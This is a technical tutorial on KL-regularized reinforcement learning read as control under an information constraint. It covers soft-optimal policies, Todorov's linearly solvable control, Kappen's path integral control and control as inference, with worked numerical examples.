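# KL-regularized reinforcement learning and control as inference, read as control under an information constraint

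## What does it mean to charge a policy for information?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. In the textbook version, the objective is to collect as much reward as possible. Many current methods also subtract a penalty proportional to how far the program's behaviour departs from a reference behaviour. They measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, so the approach is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Engineers have used such penalties to make control problems easier to solve, to keep a program from settling too early on one way of acting, and to keep a language model close to what it was before training on rewards began.

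KL divergence is measured in units of information, so one can read the penalty as charging the policy a fixed amount of reward for each unit by which it diverges from the reference. A policy that matches the reference incurs no penalty, and a departure is worth making only if the extra reward offsets the penalty.

### Policies, rewards and nats

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s and an agent takes an action a. The agent collects a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Its expected reward is the average over all the randomness in the process, including the policy's own choices. The total over many steps is the sum of the rewards, sometimes with a discount on later ones. Ortega, Braun and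 colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so without a penalty there is always a best policy that never randomizes.

The entropy of a random choice, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain its outcome is. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural and the bit when the logarithm is base 2. One bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice with a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

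The KL divergence compares two distributions. For a policy π and a reference policy π0 in state s it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ),

the expected log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's, with the expectation taken over the actions the policy itself produces. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, give it a reading in terms of codes: if someone designs an efficient code for actions on the assumption that they come from π0, and they really come from π, the divergence is the average extra length of the code. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is infinite if the policy ever takes an action to which the reference gives no probability at all. The information cost of a policy is this divergence summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over the policy's own behaviour.

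The information cost is closely related to the mutual information between state and action, I(S;A), which measures in nats how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action, on average. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the policy to the overall distribution of its actions, ignoring the state. The information cost can be positive even when the mutual information is zero. For example, an animal that turns left four times in five, whatever its surroundings, has a positive information cost against a uniform reference, but its turns carry no information about where it is. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) draw this distinction in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, noting that a KL penalty against a prior policy penalizes the policy's complexity but does not directly address the rate at which information passes from the environment to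 the agent.

### The objective and its solution

Write λ for the price of information, in units of reward per nat. For a single decision in state s, the objective is expected reward minus λ times the information cost:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a) − λ KL(π‖π0).

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, derive this expression by starting with a constraint instead of a penalty. Their agent has a prior strategy and may depart from it by at most a fixed amount of information. They maximize expected reward within that limit, using a Lagrange multiplier to turn the constraint into a penalty. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher λ.

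The problem has an exact solution:

π†(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/λ).

The soft-optimal policy is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Z is called the partition function, a name from statistical physics.

The shortest proof appears, for whole trajectories, in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it to get the reward on its own: r = λ ln(π†/π0) + λ ln Z. Put that into the objective. The reference cancels, which leaves

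J(π) = λ ln Z(s) − λ KL(π‖π†).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second lowers the total unless π equals π†. So π† is the only maximizer, and the maximum, λ ln Z(s), is the soft value of the state. The same formula holds over many steps, with the soft value of the next state added to the immediate reward.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through a more familiar derivation line by line. It adds a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero, which gives r − λ(ln(π/π0) + 1) + μ = 0. Solving for π gives the same exponential. The objective is strictly concave, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, so the stationary point is the unique maximum.

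The first proof has the advantage of showing how much a policy loses by not being soft-optimal: exactly λ times its KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this result to justify comparing training methods by a single score, reward minus the KL penalty, because that score is the divergence from the soft-optimal policy, rescaled and shifted.

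Only the ratio r/λ enters the solution, so doubling both the rewards and λ doesn't change the policy. Many papers therefore work with β = 1/λ, the rationality parameter. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the limiting cases. As λ falls to zero (β to infinity), the exponential factor outweighs the reference, and the policy concentrates on the action with the highest reward, provided the reference gives that action nonzero probability. The soft value then becomes that highest reward. As λ grows without limit (β to zero), every exponential factor tends to one, the policy returns to the reference, and the soft value becomes the reference's expected reward. Ortega and Braun also allow negative β, which describes an agent that leans toward bad outcomes and, as β goes to negative infinity, always picks the worst.

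Between the extremes, the soft-optimal policy by design gets less reward than it could, so the standard for learning well changes. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies repeated choice among a fixed set of actions with unknown rewards. In this setting, an algorithm's total shortfall on the penalized objective can grow only logarithmically with time, even though the algorithm may not be the best available when judged by reward alone.

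### A mouse with some cheese

The following example is from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024), which uses it to introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how much better soft-optimal pursuit of a utility function predicts a policy's actions than chance does. A mouse in the middle of a corridor sees a piece of cheese on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. It gets a reward of +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

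Its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Against a uniform reference, a mouse that tosses a coin, the information cost is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats,

or 0.278 bits. The mouse goes left and right equally often overall, so its state-blind average is also a coin toss, and here the mutual information between cheese and movement is 0.193 nats as well. A mouse that went left four times in five wherever the cheese lay would cost the same 0.193 nats against the coin. Its mutual information would be zero, and so would its expected reward.

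The 0.8 policy is optimal when λ = 1/ln 2 = 1.44 reward per nat, which is exactly one unit of reward per bit. The soft-optimal formula makes the odds of going toward the cheese exp(2/λ) to one, because the two rewards differ by 2. The mouse's odds are four to one, so 2/λ = ln 4. The mouse's expected reward minus the information penalty is then 0.6 − 1.44 × 0.193 = 0.322. The partition function gives the same number, since Z = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and λ ln Z = 1.44 × ln 1.25 = 0.322.

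At this penalty rate, a perfect mouse does worse than the soft-optimal policy. It gets a reward of 1 but uses a full bit of information, which carries a penalty of 1, so its net reward is 0. The coin-tossing mouse also nets 0, because it gets no reward and uses no information. Each mouse's policy is 0.223 nats from the soft-optimal policy, and at 1.44 per nat, that distance accounts for the whole 0.322 by which each falls short.

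### The value–information frontier

Changing λ changes how much accuracy is worth buying. For the mouse, with the coin toss as reference, the soft-optimal policies run as follows.

| Probability of going toward the cheese | Expected reward | Information cost (nats) | Price λ | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 4.93 | 0.101 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.193 | 1.44 | 0.322 |
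| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.368 | 0.91 | 0.465 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.637 | 0.44 | 0.703 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third columns trace the value–information frontier, which is the smallest information cost at which each level of expected reward can be achieved. Soft-optimal policies always lie on it. If another policy achieved the same expected reward at a lower information cost, it would score higher on the objective, and the soft-optimal policy would not be optimal. A policy off the frontier has a higher information cost than its expected reward requires, like the mouse with the fixed habit of turning left.

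The curve gets steeper as it rises. Moving from 50% to 60% accuracy adds 0.2 to the expected reward for 0.020 nats, while moving from 80% to 90% adds the same 0.2 for 0.175 nats, almost nine times as much. The slope at each point is 1/λ, where λ is the value that makes that point optimal. If a little more information added more than λ of reward per nat, the policy would do better to use more, and if it added less, the policy would do better to use less.

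Tishby and Polani compare the trade-off to lossy compression, where the goal is to describe a signal in as few bits as possible at a given level of distortion. Here, lost reward takes the place of distortion. *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (2018) presents a similar curve, with a limit on mutual information. The curve runs smoothly from the case where the state provides no information about which action to take to the case of complete information.

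### Two origins and an open choice

The idea has several roots, two of which matter for reading the penalty as a charge for information. The first is the work of Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In the abstract of a 2010 talk, he complained that reinforcement learning had so far ignored information seeking, and argued that Shannon's measures offer the only consistent way to trade information against expected future reward. Rubin, Shamir and Tishby then worked out such a trade-off for Markov decision processes. Their "control information" obeys the same kind of step-by-step recursion as value, so one can combine the two into a single quantity, the free energy, and optimize it. This gave a reason to use randomized policies, which are never necessary for maximizing reward alone.

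The other root is bounded rationality, the study of decision-making with limited time, computation or knowledge. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) took as axioms that gains in utility are real numbers that depend only on choice probabilities, add up over successive choices, and are always higher for more probable choices. It follows that the gain is a constant times the logarithm of the probability. The constant converts information into utility and plays the role of λ. From there they derived the trade-off between expected utility and KL divergence from an initial default policy. The axioms are open to question because they tie utility to choice probability from the outset. They also leave open which resource the KL term measures in a physical machine or a brain.

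Both lines of work need a reference distribution, or prior, against which to measure the information they charge for. Rubin, Shamir and Tishby used a fixed uniform distribution over actions, which Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) call a "default plan". In *A space of goals*, they compare several measures of this kind and find that the measures typically differ in the prior they use. They illustrate an odd consequence of the uniform prior with a grid where the goal lies north or east of every square. Half of the moves are never relevant, but the uniform prior still charges the agent in every square for ruling them out. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) instead charges for the flow of information from states to actions, which needs no predefined reference.

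The information cost depends heavily on the choice of reference, even when the mouse's behaviour and reward stay the same. If the reference already goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the cost drops from 0.193 nats to zero. If the reference avoids the cheese 80% of the time, the cost is 0.832 nats. If the reference goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, the cost is 0.044 nats, and the mouse is soft-optimal only when λ is about −2.5. Under Ortega and Braun's reading of negative values, this mouse would lean away from cheese.

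Behaviour alone does not determine the reward either. Ortega, Braun and colleagues remark in a footnote that for any policy one can construct an objective that it optimizes. With a KL penalty of any weight λ, a policy π is soft-optimal if the reward of each action is λ ln(π/π0), provided the reference π0 gives positive probability to every action that π takes. This leaves open whether the number of nats charged to a trained policy reflects the goals it pursues or the choice of reference.

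## Why does a KL control cost make a control problem linear?

For a single decision, the optimal trade-off between reward and information has a closed form. Over many steps the problem is harder, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the maximum achievable sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Finding this maximum requires a separate optimization in every state, and each optimization depends on the values being solved for. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) described a class of problems, called linearly solvable Markov decision processes, in which a KL control cost removes these optimizations and leaves linear equations.

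### From the Bellman equation to a linear one

In an ordinary decision process the controller picks a symbol such as "left", and the environment turns it into a probability distribution over next states. Todorov lets the controller pick the distribution directly. In state x it chooses u(x'|x), the probability of moving to each next state x'. Without control the system would follow its passive dynamics p(x'|x), for example a random walk. Each step costs

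q(x) + KL(u(·|x)‖p(·|x)),

where q can be any function of the state. Here u is the policy, p is the reference policy, and the price of information λ is one, so all costs are in nats. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, motivate the charge by imagining a system that follows its passive dynamics for free, and note that it rules out any transition those dynamics never make.

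Let v(x) be the smallest expected total cost from state x until the system reaches a goal state. This is the soft value with its sign reversed, because control theorists count costs where reinforcement learning counts rewards. The Bellman equation is

v(x) = q(x) + min_u { KL(u‖p) + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') }.

Now define the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where little cost remains. Write G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x') for the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. The minimization over u is the single-decision problem again, with p as the reference, −v(x') as the reward and G(x) as the partition function. Its minimum is therefore −ln G(x), and the optimal transitions are

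u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G(x).

What is left of the Bellman equation is v(x) = q(x) − ln G(x), and exponentiating it gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

This equation is linear in z. The minimum over all distributions has a known formula, so there is no search over actions. That formula is the logarithm of an average, so exponentiating it leaves a plain average.

At goal states, the final cost determines z. Every other state contributes one linear equation, and a standard solver solves these equations together. Todorov compares this with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Solving the linear system takes about as much work as one evaluation, which is half of one round of policy iteration.

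If the KL term has a weight λ other than one, the same derivation works with q/λ in place of q and z = exp(−v/λ). *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this form, with a default policy that generates the passive dynamics. The KL penalty still applies to next states, so if two actions have the same effect on the state, preferring one of them adds no penalty, although it would if the KL penalty applied to actions.

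### A two-state example

Suppose that a system in state A moves to the goal with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays in A. Each step in A costs 1, and the goal costs nothing, so z(goal) = 1. The linear equation for A is

z(A) = e^(−1) (0.5 z(A) + 0.5),

which gives z(A) = 0.184/0.816 = 0.225. The total cost is −ln 0.225 = 1.49. The optimal chance of leaving is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.225) = 0.816.

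One can check the total by adding up what the controller pays. Its information cost per step is

0.816 ln(0.816/0.5) + 0.184 ln(0.184/0.5) = 0.216 nats.

With a 0.816 chance of leaving, the system spends 1/0.816 = 1.225 steps in A on average. Each step costs 1.216, and 1.225 × 1.216 = 1.49. Other leaving probabilities do worse:

| Chance of leaving A | Expected steps in A | Nats per step | Nats per episode | Total cost |
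|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (passive) | 2.000 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 0.700 | 1.429 | 0.082 | 0.118 | 1.546 |
| 0.816 (optimal) | 1.225 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 1.490 |
| 0.900 | 1.111 | 0.368 | 0.409 | 1.520 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.693 |

Averaging over passive runs, in which the system is not controlled, gives the same z. Half of these runs leave after one step, at a cost of 1, a quarter after two steps, at a cost of 2, and so on. The average of exp(−cost) is therefore 0.184 + 0.034 + 0.006 + … = 0.225. Todorov shows that, in general, the desirability of a state is the average of exp(−total state cost) over passive runs that start there. One can therefore estimate the optimal cost by simulating the system without control.

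Raising the step cost makes the information cost a smaller share of the total. If each step in A costs 40, the total is 40.69. Dividing by 40 gives 1.02, close to the true shortest path length of one step. Todorov applied the linear method, also with a step cost of 40, to a map of 190,914 internet routers. After rounding down, it recovered every shortest path length exactly, and it ran about five times faster than dynamic programming. The step cost cannot grow without limit, because exp(−q) eventually becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

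### Tasks without an end

If a task never ends, the total cost is usually infinite, and the natural aim is a low average cost per step, c. Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, give a short derivation of this case. The steps are the same as before, and the result is

exp(−c) z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

This is an eigenvalue problem. The matrix has entries exp(−q(x)) p(x'|x), z is an eigenvector, and exp(−c) is the eigenvalue. If the passive dynamics can get from any state to any other and do not cycle with a fixed period, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the matrix has exactly one positive eigenvector, up to scale, and that its eigenvalue is the largest. Any positive vector converges to that eigenvector if we repeatedly multiply it by the matrix and rescale it each time.

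One of Todorov's examples is a coin that the controller can bias. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the coin is fair without control. The matrix has rows (0.184, 0.184) and (0.5, 0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 0.684, so c = −ln 0.684 = 0.380. The optimal controller throws heads 26.9% of the time. Its average cost per toss is 0.269 for heads plus 0.111 nats for the bias, which add up to 0.380. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 per toss.

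Discounting makes the problem nonlinear. With a discount factor γ, the future cost enters as γv, and since z = exp(−v), exp(−γv) is z^γ, which is not linear in z. Discounted rewards are very common in reinforcement learning, so this excludes many problems in the field.

### Continuous systems and the role of noise

In 2005, Kappen independently derived the continuous version in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*. In the one-dimensional case, a particle drifts along a line, random noise moves it with variance ν per unit time, and a controller adds a push u at an energy cost of ½Ru² per unit time. The cost has no explicit KL term.

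The quadratic energy cost is also an information cost, because it is proportional to a KL divergence. Over a short time h, the uncontrolled position has a Gaussian distribution with variance νh. The push u shifts the mean by uh without changing the variance. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, here u²h/(2ν). The energy cost over the same interval is ½Ru²h, which is λ = Rν times the KL divergence, so λ is the energy cost per nat.

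Kappen arrives at the same constant from the differential equation for the optimal cost J. Minimizing over u leaves the square of J's slope in the equation, which makes it nonlinear. Substituting J = −λ ln ψ, where ψ corresponds to z, produces another squared term from the noise with the opposite sign, and the two cancel when λ = Rν.

In a noisier system, the same push produces a smaller KL divergence, because its effect could more easily have happened by chance. Doubling the noise variance halves the divergence in nats. If R stays fixed, it also doubles the weight on each nat, so the control energy penalty does not change.

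In one dimension some λ always works, but in several dimensions the same λ has to work in every direction. Kappen explains in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* that control must therefore be penalized heavily in directions with little noise and lightly in noisy ones, and that the controller cannot push at all in a direction with no noise. Some mechanical systems meet this condition naturally. A force changes position only by changing velocity, so the condition holds if the noise is also a random force. A machine with a precise motor along one axis and a noisy motor along another violates the condition if the penalty for using each motor is low.

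Noise can also change the best plan qualitatively. In one of Kappen's examples, a particle has to pass through one of two narrow slits, at +1 and −1, after a time T. The optimal push at position x is

u = (tanh(x/(νT)) − x)/T.

For ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5, the push is −0.13, toward the middle, with two time units left, and +0.52, toward the nearer slit, with half a unit left. The switch happens at T = 1/ν. Before then, the noise will probably carry the particle toward one slit or the other anyway, so steering toward one early wastes control effort. Without noise, the controller would head for the nearer slit from the start.

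The average over passive runs becomes an integral over all possible paths, which gives path integral control its name. To find the optimal push, one simulates uncontrolled trajectories, weights each by exp(−cost/λ), and takes the weighted average of their initial random movements. This can fail when uncontrolled trajectories rarely succeed. For a similar two-slit problem, Kappen reports errors of up to about 6 in the estimated cost with 100,000 uncontrolled trajectories, most of which hit the barrier. Steering the trajectories toward the slits, and correcting the weights for the steering, reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with 100 trajectories per starting point.

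*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the method's later use in robot learning and in model predictive path integral control, which recomputes the plan as the system moves. Neu and Gómez list applications to aggressive car manoeuvres and teams of quadrotors.

### What linearity makes possible

Because the equation for desirability is linear, its solutions can be added together. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov considers tasks with the same passive dynamics, running costs and goal states, but different final costs f_k. If a new task's final cost f satisfies exp(−f) = Σ w_k exp(−f_k) at every goal state, its desirability is Σ w_k z_k everywhere, where z_k is the desirability for task k. The new optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones, with weights in each state proportional to w_k z_k(x), and requires no further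 optimization.

The rule blends exponentiated costs rather than averaging the costs themselves. Suppose a corridor has three exits. In one task, the cost is 0 at the left exit, 2 in the middle and 5 on the right, and in another the costs are reversed. Averaging the costs gives 2.5, 2 and 2.5, so the middle is best. Blending with equal weights gives 0.69, 2 and 0.69, so either end is best. The blended task is closer to "reach one target or the other" than to a compromise. Todorov tried this on a simulated arm with about 20 million discrete states, which the linear solver handled in under two minutes. A controller blended from two targets took the hand to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses the same property to build a hierarchical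 scheme in which many subtasks influence the transitions in parallel.

Learning also becomes simpler. After each observed transition from x to x', Todorov's Z-learning moves its estimate of z(x) toward exp(−q(x)) z(x'). It learns the optimal cost while the system follows its passive dynamics, and it doesn't need a separate value for each action. On a grid-world task it learned faster than Q-learning, the standard method that stores a value for each state and action. Neu and Gómez let the state costs change arbitrarily from round to round. In that setting, if a learner always plays the best controller for the costs seen so far, its total cost exceeds that of the best fixed controller by an amount that grows only as the squared logarithm of time.

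The inverse problem, inferring costs from behaviour, also becomes tractable. Todorov reduces it to minimizing a convex function, so any local minimum is also a global one. The two-state case can be solved by hand. An observer sees the system leave A with probability 0.816, or odds of 4.44 to one, and knows that the passive odds are even. Dividing the observed odds by the passive odds gives 1/z(A), so v(A) = ln 4.44 = 1.49. Substituting z(A) into the linear equation gives q(A) = 1, the true step cost.

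This inference depends on knowing the passive dynamics. An observer who believed that the uncontrolled system leaves A with probability 0.8 would infer a step cost of about 0.08 from the same behaviour.

### Which problems fit

In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) identify the key restriction, which is that the controller can produce exactly the transitions that could also happen by chance. It can change their probabilities, for example by making rare transitions common.

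Todorov's controller can also reweight the environment's own randomness, which most agents cannot do. Suppose chance sends a system to one of two states with equal probability, one with a remaining cost of 0 and the other with a remaining cost of 2. An agent with no influence over the outcome faces an expected cost of 1. Todorov's controller can shift the odds toward the first state, which lowers the expected total to −ln(0.5 + 0.5e^(−2)) = 0.57, including the KL cost of the shift.

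In *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020), the controller lacks this freedom because it can change only the probabilities of actions, not the physics. The equation is still linear if each action's outcome is deterministic, but not if outcomes are random. The average over outcomes then lies outside the logarithm, and exponentiating an average of logarithms does not give the average of the original quantities.

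The KL form of the cost is less essential. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) replaces it with a Rényi divergence, a family with a parameter α that includes KL as a limiting case, and adjusts the objective for risk. The equation is then linear in exp(−(1−α)v). The controller avoids variability in cost when α is positive and seeks it when α is negative, and α → 0 recovers the KL case. In the two-state example, the risk-adjusted cost from A is 1.31 at α = −1, 1.49 at α = 0 and 1.66 at α = 0.5.

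The number of states also limits this approach. There is one linear equation for each state, and when a continuous space is divided into cells, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014) avoid this by learning a smaller, discrete description of the system from data and solving the control problem there. An approximate version of their method scaled to a problem with 25 dimensions.

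Ordinary decision processes, with a fixed list of actions and arbitrary costs, can only be approximated by a linear problem. Todorov looks for a state cost q and passive dynamics p under which each original action, treated as a distribution over next states, has its original cost. He then solves the linear problem and replaces each optimal distribution with the nearest available action. He tested this on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, ten levels of repair spending and 50 time steps. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimum, while a random policy cost 64% more. He had no general bound on the error.

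This construction chooses the passive dynamics to make the costs match. They need not resemble how the machine behaves without repairs, so the policy's KL divergence from them does not necessarily measure how much repairs change the machine's behaviour.

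## In what sense is choosing actions a form of inference?

If state costs are never negative, exp(−q) lies between zero and one, and we can also read Todorov's desirability as a probability. Suppose an uncontrolled system faces a test at every step and passes with probability exp(−q). The desirability of a state is then the probability of passing every test from that state onward, and the optimal controller moves between states with the same probabilities as the runs that pass every test. In the two-state example, a run that starts in A passes every test with probability 0.225. The probability of leaving A on the first step and passing every test is 0.5 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.184. Among the runs that pass, 0.184/0.225 ≈ 81.6% therefore leave A on the first step, which matches the optimal controller's probability of leaving A.

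Control as inference means assuming that things went well and using Bayes' rule to work out which actions probably came before. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for smoothing noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

### Optimality variables

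Levine's tutorial is the usual reference for the modern version. It starts with a model of how states and actions follow one another when the actions come from a reference policy π0, which Levine takes to be uniform. To each step it adds a binary "optimality" variable O, with

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a)).

This formula is for λ = 1, and for other values r/λ replaces r. It gives a valid probability only if no reward is positive. If the number of steps is fixed, subtracting the largest reward from every reward meets this condition without changing the resulting policy. Levine chose the exponential, which he concedes may look arbitrary at first, because conditioning on O = 1 at every step then gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

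For the mouse in the corridor, with λ = 1.44, subtracting 1 from each reward makes them 0 and −2. A move toward the cheese is then optimal with probability 1, and a move away with probability exp(−2/1.44) = 0.25. If the mouse picks its direction by tossing a fair coin, the probability that it moves toward the cheese and the move is optimal is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The probability that it moves away and the move is optimal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Given that the move was optimal, the probability that it was toward the cheese is therefore 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, which is the same probability with which the soft-optimal mouse moves toward the cheese.

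Over many steps, the calculation runs backward from the end. Let m(s,a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal, given the current state and action, and let m(s) be the same probability before the choice of action. These "backward messages" satisfy

m(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) Σ p(s'|s,a) m(s'),

m(s) = Σ π0(a|s) m(s,a),

where m(s') is the message for the following step. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action:

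π(a|s) = π0(a|s) m(s,a) / m(s).

We write Q = ln m(s,a) and V = ln m(s). If each action has one possible outcome, the sum over next states has a single term and Q = r + V(s'), the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The other two equations become V = ln Σ π0 exp(Q) and π = π0 exp(Q − V), which are the formulas for the soft value and the soft-optimal policy. So when the dynamics are deterministic, exact conditioning gives the soft-optimal policy.

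### Optimism about chance

When outcomes are random, the logarithm of the first equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln Σ p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')).

The average over next states is now an average of exponentials, and one very good outcome can dominate it. Consider a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The sure reward scores 1. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.1, but it scores

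ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e^10) = 5.4.

If the reference policy chooses each of the two actions with probability 0.5, the conditioned policy chooses the gamble 98.8% of the time. The conditioned policy's expected reward is 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the reference policy.

Bayes' rule is correct here, since most choices that turn out to be optimal are winning gambles, much as most people with sudden fortunes of a certain size may be lottery winners. But conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as those of actions. Given that the step was optimal, the gamble wins with probability 99.6%. An agent that adopts the conditioned action probabilities doesn't get these odds, because it controls only its actions. Levine describes the exact solution as one in which the agent may also influence the dynamics, at a penalty for departing from the true ones. With a 99.6% chance of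 winning, the gamble's average reward would be 9.96, and subtracting the penalty of 4.56 nats for changing its odds leaves 5.4. Todorov's controller has the same freedom when it reweights the environment's randomness.

Lowering λ makes the problem worse. The sure reward scores 1 at every λ, but the gamble's score rises from 0.17 at λ = 10 to 9.5 at λ = 0.1, overtaking the sure reward at about λ = 2.6. As λ goes to zero, the gamble's score approaches 10, its highest possible reward.

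In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. They write each one as the maximum of a shared term plus an entropy term. Ordinary conditioning includes the entropy of both actions and outcomes, a search for the single most likely trajectory includes neither, and planning includes only the entropy of outcomes. They conclude that the older calculations are adequate only when the dynamics contain little randomness.

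But dropping the entropy of actions does not by itself remove the optimism. Their planning objective still averages exponentiated rewards, with a risk parameter that corresponds to 1/λ. When that parameter is one, the gamble still scores 5.4. The objective becomes ordinary expected reward only as the parameter goes to zero.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's fix uses variational inference, which replaces a difficult distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. The family contains only trajectory distributions in which the environment follows its true probabilities, so only the policy can vary. The dynamics then cancel out of the KL divergence between the approximation and the original distribution. Minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing expected reward minus the policy's KL divergence from π0, summed over the steps. If π0 is uniform, this objective is expected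 reward plus the policy's entropy, up to a constant.

The recursion becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s').

The average over outcomes now lies outside the logarithm, so the gamble scores its expected reward of 0.1.

| | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the gamble | 5.40 | 0.10 |
| Score of the sure reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chance of choosing the gamble | 98.8% | 28.9% |
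| Chance of winning that the calculation assumes | 99.6% | 1% |
| Expected reward in practice | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Information cost of the choice (nats) | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Holding the dynamics fixed matters if we read the KL term as a penalty on the policy, because the whole divergence then comes from the policy. Exact conditioning moves the trajectory distribution 5.13 nats away from the coin-tossing agent's, but only 0.63 of these come from the choice of actions. The other 4.50 come from luck in the transitions.

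The restriction is unusual for variational inference, where researchers normally restrict the family of distributions because the exact answer is too hard to compute, and a closer approximation would be an improvement. Here the exact answer is easy to compute, but approximating it more closely would bring back the gamble. The inference gives a sensible policy only because someone first decided what the agent can and cannot control.

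### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) had already reached the same recursion in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* while working on a different problem, predicting a person's or machine's actions from past behaviour. The principle of maximum entropy recommends choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the data. Ziebart and his colleagues argue that its usual forms do not suit an agent in a random environment, because they treat future states as known in advance.

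Their alternative is causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only the states and actions so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's own transitions. Maximizing trajectory entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action has only one possible outcome and another leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Trajectory entropy is highest when each of the three possible trajectories has probability one third, so an agent maximizing it takes the uncertain action two thirds of the time. An agent maximizing causal entropy takes each action half the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra entropy from random transitions "bonus entropy".

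Ziebart and colleagues maximize causal entropy while requiring the model to match certain averages in the observed behaviour. The solution is a softmax policy whose values obey the recursion with the average outside the logarithm, and Levine notes that it is equivalent to his variational version. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if the dynamics are deterministic, the method is also identical to the maximum entropy model that Ziebart and others proposed in 2008.

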